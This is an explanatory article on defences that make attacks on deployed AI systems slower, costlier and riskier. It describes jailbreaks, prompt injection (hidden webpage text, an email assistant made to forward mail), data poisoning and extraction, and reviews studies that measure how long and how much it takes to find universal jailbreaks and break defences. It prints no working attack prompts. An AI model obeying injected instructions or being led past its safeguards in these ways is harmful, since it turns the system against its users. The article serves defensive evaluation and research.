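# Defences that raise the cost of attacking deployed AI systems

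## What does it mean to raise the cost of attacking an AI system?

Raising the cost of attack means assuming that some attacks will get through, and trying to make them slow, expensive and risky enough that they aren't worth attempting. The idea is much older than AI. Makers of safes rate them by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, because no safe resists forever. The problem is worse for AI systems because nobody knows how to build a useful model that resists every attempt to fool it, and often anyone with an account can try.

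A deployed AI system is a model together with the filters, tools, accounts and rules through which people use it. A bank's chatbot, for example, might consist of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), written instructions from the bank, a connection to customer records, a login page and a smaller model that screens the questions. Attackers can target any of these parts, and defenders can strengthen any of them. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or manipulation of the system.

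### The main attacks

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves ordinary computer break-ins to older taxonomies. The March 2025 edition is the current final version. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a web browser. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December.

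An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), illustrates this with a model that distinguishes cats from dogs. In a simple version, the model plots each animal by the pointiness of its ears and the shape of its pupils, and learns a line between the two groups. A real photograph contains millions of numbers instead of two, and tiny changes to many of them can move a cat across the line while a person still sees the same cat. Such errors can be dangerous on the road, where researchers have used stickers to prevent a car's vision system from recognising a stop sign.

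A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. For example, a pupil might get an AI homework tutor to give answers it is meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the system reads, turning it against its own user. For example, a recipe page might contain a line in invisible type telling any AI assistant to call the soup the best in the world, so that a user who asks for a summary gets an advertisement. This works because language models receive instructions and data through one channel and have no reliable way to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to a decades-old flaw in databases. They call attacks through content "indirect" prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection"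 for instructions that the user types.

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material where a model will learn from it or retrieve it. For example, pranksters might teach a model that a made-up word is real by putting it on enough web pages. A real case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users corrupted it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mis-train Gmail's spam filter.

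Extraction attacks obtain information that the system should not reveal. A customer might get a shop's chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions. Other attackers want the training data, or enough detail about the model to build a copy.

An attacker can use one technique for several goals. An injected instruction might stop an assistant from working, distort its answers or make it leak a file. Vassilev and colleagues class these as violations of availability, integrity and privacy, respectively. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker aims to use the system's abilities for a forbidden purpose.

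### Information and rights

Attackers have two targets, one of which is the information a system learns, reads, reveals and says. Poisoning corrupts what the system learns, and prompt injection corrupts what it reads. Extraction and jailbreaks get it to reveal or say things it shouldn't.

The other is rights, which has two meanings. In computing, a right is a permission, something a system or user is allowed to do. An email assistant may have permission to read and send messages, and an attacker who hides an instruction in an incoming message may be able to use both permissions. Researchers have shown how such an assistant could forward private mail to an attacker. In law, rights belong to people and include privacy and equal treatment. The people whose rights are affected may never have used the system. For example, an attacker who works out that someone's record was in the training data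 for a study of a rare disease may learn that person's diagnosis from that fact alone.

Often only one of the two senses applies. A thief who copies a company's model commits what Vassilev and colleagues call a "privacy compromise", even if no individual's privacy suffers. An assistant that handles benefit claims can stay within its permissions and still wrong a claimant because someone tampered with a document it read.

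### Threat models and access

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can access and what they know. A claim that a system is secure means little without one. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list four things an attacker may control: some of the training data, the queries to the model, the outside documents it reads, and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

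Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can only send queries and read the answers, like an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers test defences against white-box attacks even where real ones are rare, because a defence that survives the worst case should survive milder ones.

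Keeping a model's parameters secret makes it harder to attack, but the protection is incomplete because some attacks that work on open-weight models also work on closed commercial systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its parameters, so an attacker can do the slow part of the work there unobserved and approach the real target only at the end.

Threat models have widened considerably. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) recounts that early studies typically let the attacker change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of its range. The limit was artificial, but it clearly defined success as any permitted change that altered the label. Researchers have worked on this toy problem for a decade, and it remains largely unsolved. An attacker can type anything into a language model, and in some threat models can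 also retrain it. Retraining was not a serious attack on image classifiers, because anyone can train one to fail. But retraining a language model can serve an attacker who wants forbidden information and does not care whether the model's other skills survive. Success is also less clearly defined, since a person or another model must now judge whether text is harmful.

### Why defenders do not promise security

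Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so defenders mostly adopt measures because they seem to work. The guarantees researchers have obtained relied on tight limits, such as a bound on pixel changes. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models as long as nobody can bound the attack or define the harm.

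*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that a complete guarantee is impossible, by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of rules proves every mathematical truth. Suppose a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, and a checker confirms a statement only when it has a proof. The statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n" must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length n or less. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and print the first x for which the checker confirms the statement. This program needs a fixed part plus about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. If it ever printed an x, it would disprove the statement the checker had confirmed. For large n, the checker therefore never confirms the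 statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many of them.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this goes further than the proof. The truths that the checker misses concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would let no jailbreak through. The paper also makes a simpler point that is harder to dispute. Current models accept prompts as long as a shelf of books, and there are not enough resources on Earth to test every possible prompt.

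The constructive part of the paper is about making attacks take more effort. The theorem doesn't give attackers a way to find the prompts it predicts, and each time defenders add a rule, prompts that used to work may stop working. In June, NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Some researchers go further, arguing that a system that stops attacks with high probability may be secure enough in practice. Rando and colleagues report this view without endorsing it.

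### The attacker's calculation

What "worth it" means can be written as a sum. An attack pays only if

npV − C − nc − L > 0

Here n is the number of times the attacker uses the method, p the chance that a use succeeds, and V the gain from a success. C is the one-time cost of developing the method, c the cost of each use, and L the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment times the chance of incurring it. To profit, the attacker therefore needs n to exceed (C + L)/(pV − c). If pV is no bigger than c, no use makes money on average, so repeating the attack doesn't help.

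Suppose a fraudster spends $10,000 developing an attack that works one time in ten, brings in $60 when it works and costs $1 to try. The expected net gain is $5 per target. With no penalty, the fraudster breaks even after 2,000 targets and is $90,000 ahead after 20,000. An attack that cost the same to develop but worked against only one target would have to bring in more than $10,000 from that victim to make a profit.

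Reusable attacks matter most because the effort of developing one is spread across every use, so with enough reuse the effort per attack becomes negligible. Anyone who copies a published method, such as a universal jailbreak, avoids almost all of that effort.

The same figures show where a defender gets the most for the effort. Doubling the development cost moves the break-even point from 2,000 targets to 4,000. Halving the success rate moves it to 5,000. Raising the cost of each try from $1 to $6 removes the profit at any scale. Suppose instead that each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the method, which the defender then blocks for good. The fraudster gets about 1,000 uses on average, earns $5,000 from them and loses $5,000 overall after the development cost, even without being punished.

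This calculation describes fraudsters and spammers better than spies or fanatics. For someone who wants to cause mass harm, V may be enormous and a single success may be enough, so deterrence has to work through C and p, or through fear of capture. Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe, so a safeguard they don't know about can stop an attempt but can't discourage them from making it.

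### Difficulty, expense and risk

ARI describes how security practitioners deter attackers by increasing the difficulty, expense and risk of an attack. An attack is more difficult when a stolen password is useless without the right device and network. It is more expensive when a benefit fraudster must buy fake identities and forge pay stubs, to the point where the attack "may cost more than it pays". Risk grows with repetition, since a burglar can easily break one window but will face cameras, alarms and police by making a habit of it. The main defences for AI systems increase difficulty, expense and risk unevenly.

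| Defence | Effect on the sum | Main lever |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist attack | lowers p, raises C | difficulty |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | lower p, raise C | difficulty |
| Vetting of training and retrieved data | lowers p, raises C | difficulty |
| Limits on an agent's permissions | lower V | none of the three: a smaller prize |
| Identity checks | raise c and L | expense, risk |
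| Usage limits | lower n, raise c | expense |
| Monitoring and quick repair | lower n, raise L | expense, risk |
| Laws and prosecution | raise L | risk |

Each of these defences has drawbacks for honest users. Query limits hinder legitimate work, and Vassilev and colleagues note that systems optimised for robustness can become less accurate and less fair.

Defence in depth means layering different safeguards so that one failure is not enough for an attack to succeed. ARI calculates that if each of five layers stops 90% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks pass all five. But independence is a large assumption. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems may fail together with the models they monitor, which is plausible when both are language models with similar training. If one attack in a hundred exploits a weakness that all five layers share, about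 1% get through, a thousand times ARI's figure.

Repeated attempts also make a low success rate less protective. Even if each attempt has a 0.001% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100,000 varied attempts should expect about one success. ARI concedes that these layers raise the difficulty and cost of an attack but don't change the risk of punishment. An attacker who loses only a few seconds and an anonymous account on a failed attempt can try again, so layers of filters need to be paired with a measure that makes each attempt cost money or carry a chance of getting caught.

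## How is the cost of an attack measured?

Researchers measure how hard an AI system is to attack in four main ways: how often attacks succeed, how many hours an expert needs, how much computation an attack uses, and how many dollars it costs. In the attacker's sum, the success rate is p, the chance that a use succeeds. Hours, computation and dollars are mostly estimates of C, the one-time cost of developing a method. None of the four measures includes the value of a success to the attacker or the expected penalty.

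### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It is popular because it is easy to measure. Testers apply an attack to a list of harmful requests and count how many get a harmful answer.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a typical measure, the share of requests a model refuses. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request that wasn't refused was a successful attack, and every try had the same chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 2.4 tries per success against GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.8 against Astra. Whether that difference matters depends on how much time and money each try takes, which refusal rates don't measure.

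The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the test allows. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth try. If the test allows ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times as many tries.

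Finally, the measurement depends on which attacks the tester uses. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests, with a panel of three judge models voting on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises, which are fixed in advance, almost never worked, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which kept adjusting to the model's replies. A tester who tried only the static disguises would have reported a success rate near zero for both models.

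### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures how long an attack takes a skilled person. The institute, a government body, employs red-teamers, who attack systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Against the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, so comparing their success rates would not have shown any progress.

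The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The 40-fold rise applies to the best-defended topic on well-defended systems. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave a wider range of times that month in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He reported that a single model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models with downloadable parameters had improved much less, since an attacker can simply remove their safeguards.

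Models' capability was only weakly related to their resistance to attack in data from a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. Some researchers had expected more intelligent models to be harder to fool. The institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks against it. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. Davies attributes most of the progress in resistance to deliberate investment, such as extra training and classifiers, which are smaller models that judge whether an input or output should be blocked. A more capable model could even be easier to attack if the classifiers around it don't improve too. Davies concedes that GPQA is a crude measure of capability, so resistance could still be more strongly linked to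 some other skill.

More recent attacks have taken a similar amount of time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported in May 2026 that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

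Defences may have improved between 2025 and 2026 even though the figure fell from seven expert hours to six, because the topics were different and the attackers had improved too. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the red team develops more sophisticated methods. An expert can therefore do more in an hour each year, so expert hours are a poor measure of change over long periods.

Attack time is "a pretty rough metric", as Davies puts it. It depends on the attacker's skill, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also leaves out some of the effort behind automated attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused a request. Attack time includes neither the computation nor the earlier work of writing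 the algorithm.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. If a team found jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate, a single seven-hour search would be statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. The institute's experts don't search at random, but one or two timings still can't give a precise estimate.

Hours are easy to convert into money. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour for an expert, 10 minutes costs $25 and seven hours costs $1,050, which is not much for a universal jailbreak. The scarcity of people who can do the work protects these systems more than the price of their time does.

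### Computation

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the same idea to language models by counting floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). Running a model with N parameters on a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2NL operations. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 teraFLOPs, to process 250 tokens. Unlike time or price, this count doesn't depend on which chip is used.

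To measure a model, the researchers attack it with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps for each and moving on once a judge model records a success. After every step, they plot the share of requests the attack has broken against the average computation used per request so far. The points form a risk-compute curve, which crosses 50% at the average computation per request needed to break half the requests.

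For example, suppose each step takes 4 teraFLOPs, and an attack breaks three of ten requests at the first step and two more at the second. The attack runs the first step on all ten requests and the second on the remaining seven, so it breaks half the requests and uses an average of 17 × 4 ÷ 10, or 6.8 teraFLOPs, per request.

The researchers tested ten models small enough to run on one graphics card, using three attacks that need very different amounts of computation. The attack that needs the most uses the model's parameters to search for a prompt, running the model more than 100 times per step. In the intermediate attack, another language model revises the prompt after each failure. The attack that needs the least uses ready-made templates. For four of the models, the table gives the computation, in teraFLOPs, needed for an attack to succeed on half the requests.

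| Model | Expensive attack | Intermediate attack | Cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | never reached half | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model is 20 times as hard to break as the small one when measured with the more resource-intensive attack, but only 2.8 times as hard when measured with the template attack, which takes fewer resources. After ten steps, the templates had still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model, against 99% for the small one. An attacker who is free to choose would use the templates.

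Even the 20-fold rise comes in large part from the model's size. Computation per step grows with the number of parameters, so running the same number of steps against a model about 15 times as big takes about 15 times as much computation, even if the model resists no better. The computation needed for the less demanding attack rises less, partly because it includes running a judge model whose size stays the same.

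Extra safety training made the cheap and intermediate attacks on the Qwen3 model somewhat more expensive, but it made the model easier to break with the expensive attack, which had never succeeded on half the requests against the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used hostile prompts in ordinary language, whereas the expensive attack finds unnatural strings of text. A company that tested with only one attack could have judged either model safer, depending on the attack. For an attacker who can use all three, the relevant cost is the lowest in each row, which the training raised by about 16%.

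The researchers also used the method to compare four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose makers published its intermediate stages. They found that the finished model was considerably easier to attack than an earlier version. The version trained on example answers was the hardest to break, and the lower-compute attack needed 52.4 teraFLOPs to break half the requests. Two further rounds of training reduced this to 25.7 teraFLOPs and raised the success rate after ten steps from 50% to 90%.

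A curve can also show when extra spending stops helping. Prompts that the researchers had developed on a small open model broke 15% of requests to a larger one, and further spending did not raise that share. This is evidence against the worry that attackers can do all their slow work on a model they have downloaded, though in this test they could do some of it cheaply. Costs also varied about fivefold between topics within one safety-trained model, with harassment the most expensive and cybercrime the cheapest.

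These results come from small models without the filters that surround commercial systems, and none of the attacks was adapted to a particular defence. An automated judge classified each attack as a success or failure, and all successes counted equally, whether or not the answer would be useful to a criminal. The measure also leaves out the human effort of inventing an attack. It doesn't match what most attackers pay, since a customer of a commercial model pays the provider's price per token and the provider runs the computation.

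### Dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would pay in usage fees to find one universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The final tests ran in June and July 2026.

The test used 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed to make sure they had little legitimate use. The other half were simpler and more openly malicious. The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate attacks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. A computer combined components at random to make 1,000 of the candidates, and an experienced red-teamer composed the other 500.

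Running every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested them in three stages. They first ran each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They then ran these on 24 new requests in that domain, again requiring success on half. They ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) as universal jailbreaks.

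An automated judge scored each answer for how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check the judge, five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge and the humans initially agreed on 86% of the answers. Reviewers then re-examined only the disagreements, which could only raise the agreement, and it rose to 89.0%. The judge wrongly recorded a jailbreak in 2.3% of the answers that humans considered safe, but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

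| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost by domain, excluding biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

These counts include every candidate jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate how much difference expertise made. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random candidates and 77% of the expert ones worked. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% and 46% did. Grok also answered 15 of the 180 technical requests without a jailbreak when each request was repeated up to ten times. The other three models answered two in total.

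#### How the formula works

The estimate assumes a thrifty attacker who tests candidates one at a time, drops the weak ones early and stops at the first reliable success. The cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The price per attempt is the provider's fee for one request and its answer. Suppose it is $0.02.

The attacker screens each candidate with 8 attempts, and continues to a total of 103 only if at least half of these succeed. If 10% of candidates pass the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × (103 − 8), or 17.5 attempts per candidate. Screening saves a lot of money, because the attacker would otherwise make 103 attempts on every candidate, almost six times as many. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest number of attempts that keeps the chance of accepting an attack that works only 75% of the time to about 5%, while giving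 an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time.

The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common the working ones are. If one in 50 passes both the screen and the full test, the attacker tries 50 on average.

Redundancy compares the number of working attacks with the number that are really different, judged by how many components they share. It equals 1 if they are all distinct, and 2 if ten working attacks amount to only five separate ones. With a redundancy of 2, the invented example comes to

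$0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35

The redundancy factor is questionable. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. But if one candidate in 50 works, an attacker who picks at random needs about 50 picks on average, whether or not the working candidates resemble each other. The factor is a better indication of how easily a developer could repair the model, since one fix might stop all ten variations.

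#### Why there are several prices for one model

FAR.AI's headline price for Grok 4.5 is $58, lower than any estimate in the table. It is the cost of the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks the search produced, which implies a total of about $3,700. The table's estimates come from the report's appendix and are for an attacker who wants one jailbreak in a chosen domain. This attacker pays for 103 attempts to confirm a success, whereas FAR.AI's own final stage used 72. The calculation also corrects for near-duplicates and gives less weight to borderline successes, which might fail in a repeat test. A candidate that succeeds exactly 75% of the time counts about a third as much as a certain success. These differences tend to raise the table's estimates.

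Measurement choices can also change the order of the domains. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok in cybersecurity, its cheapest domain by the simple average. In the appendix, cybersecurity costs $206 and is the most expensive domain in which any attack worked. The order of the models is much more stable. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, when the researchers varied the screening rules and thresholds.

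The announcement overstates what the $58 buys. It describes an attack that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested", but the technical report counts attacks that are universal in at least one domain, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

#### What "more than $14,200" means

When no candidate works, the number of candidates needed for a success can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. The standard substitute is the rule of three. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true share of working ones could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate 1,000 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The formula therefore uses three successes in place of zero, which gives a lower limit on the number of candidates needed, with 95% confidence.

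The limit applies to the average cost of this kind of search. A lucky attacker could pay much less. Even if the average were $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding within the first $1,420. The true average could also be far higher, or infinite if no combination of the components works. The appendix gives the same limit for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The limit therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

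Biology reached this limit for all four models, including the two that were easy to break in other areas. Better protection is probably part of the reason. When the researchers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, every provider blocked at least 80% of them before the model produced anything. For explosives, the providers of Grok and Gemini blocked none at that stage. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for expert hours also suggest that biology is better protected.

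But the judge may have contributed. In the human check, it missed 20 of the 60 real biology jailbreaks (33%), a higher rate than in any other domain. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and usually fail the 75% test. The error can't have been that uniform, because the same procedure, under expert guidance, found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the previous version. Still, finding none is weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11% of real jailbreaks.

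#### What the prices leave out

Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model is expensive, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest defences. The prices also exclude the labour of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they apply only to an attacker who already has it. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

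Labour matters most for the expert candidates. Because 77% of them work against Grok 4.5, an attacker would need only one or two, and the usage fees would be trivial. Nearly all of the cost would be the expert's time, which the formula doesn't count. The formula also leaves out the cost of accounts an attacker might lose by sending hundreds of requests about weapons.

The researchers checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct, so a fluent but wrong answer would count as a success despite being useless to the attacker. This matters because earlier studies found that some jailbreaks make a model less competent, but Timm and colleagues point to newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

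### One model measured four ways

Different measures can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which seems mediocre, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, which put it in the top cost category, above $14,200.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The testers had help that a real attacker would lack. They could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts immediately. They could also change their approach after each failure, whereas FAR.AI used a fixed set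 of candidate attacks.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The institute ran its rounds before GPT-5.6 was released, and OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak the institute reported. FAR.AI tested the model after its release, when those fixes were in place. The same is true of GPT-5.5, which the institute broke in six hours, some weeks before FAR.AI tested it and also found nothing. But the institute expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to reveal similar jailbreaks, so it did not consider the fixes a lasting solution.

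A fourth measure is computation. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one A100, a type of AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's lower limit. OpenAI tried many methods and wanted to find as many weaknesses as possible, so this figure isn't the price of a single jailbreak.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the original safeguards on, an attacker could complete 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%. OpenAI already knew about this jailbreak and had just worked to stop it, so the 0% result gives little idea of how the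 safeguards would do against a new one.

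## Why do defences that pass their tests often fail later?

Defences often fail after passing their tests because the tests used existing attacks, and attackers can design new ones. In a static test, researchers run a fixed list of attacks against the defence. OpenAI's 0% result on CyberGym came from a static test. In an adaptive test, researchers study the defence, build an attack against it and revise the attack when it fails.

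Adaptive testing follows a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and attackers can learn a lot about a system from its responses. A defence that relies on a secret design can fail suddenly, and for all its users at once.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack works. Nobody can try every attack, so the strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

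### Broken defences against adversarial examples

Researchers first learned this from image classifiers. The usual way to find an adversarial example starts with computing the model's gradient, which shows how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would change the model's error. The image is then adjusted in small steps that increase the error.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors claimed that their defences worked even against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. Attackers use the gradient to find adversarial examples, so these defences made the examples harder to find but did not remove them. Attacks adapted to the defences broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the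 other partially. The remaining two defences trained the model on adversarial examples, and the better of them kept an accuracy of 47% under attack.

Defenders then started to run adaptive tests of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. Defenders had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own, so their tests were not really adaptive. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

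Language models can now do much of the work of adapting an attack to a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own, therefore looks too strong. For images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines provable guarantees, practical strength and the ability to scale to large models.

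### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers moved to language models, many went back to static tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading the results of those tests were.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, from four families. Prompting defences add wording that restates the model's task. Training defences train the model to resist known attacks. Filters screen what goes in or comes out. Secret-knowledge defences plant a hidden signal that an injected instruction is likely to disturb. The study used three kinds of automated attack, each of which repeatedly generated a text, scored it and used the score to produce another. It also included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the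 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Among prompting defences, Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the agent encounters injected instructions. Each table cell gives the success rate of a static attack, then that of an adaptive search with up to 800 tries.

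| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

The paper highlights that static attacks succeeded against these defences at rates "as low as 1%", while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injection. On Gemini and the ordinary Llama, the static attack worked at least a fifth of the time, so even the static test showed some weakness.

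The results for GPT-5 Mini are a better argument against static testing. The static attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether either defence helped. The adaptive search suggests that Spotlighting helped, reducing the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, but the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and believe results vary a lot between runs.

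Human participants broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and hundreds of people might have tried. Among individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%. Most submissions failed, and fewer than one in a hundred worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting.

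*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on another model. Defences that blocked most static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, although the test used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

### What further rounds change

A test can also give misleading results if it stops too early. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, had three language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model had to keep a password secret. Each attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round afresh.

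| Defending model | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These are the revised figures from July. The conference abstract gave 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. The attack success rate was still rising when the test ended, so a longer test would probably have produced a higher rate.

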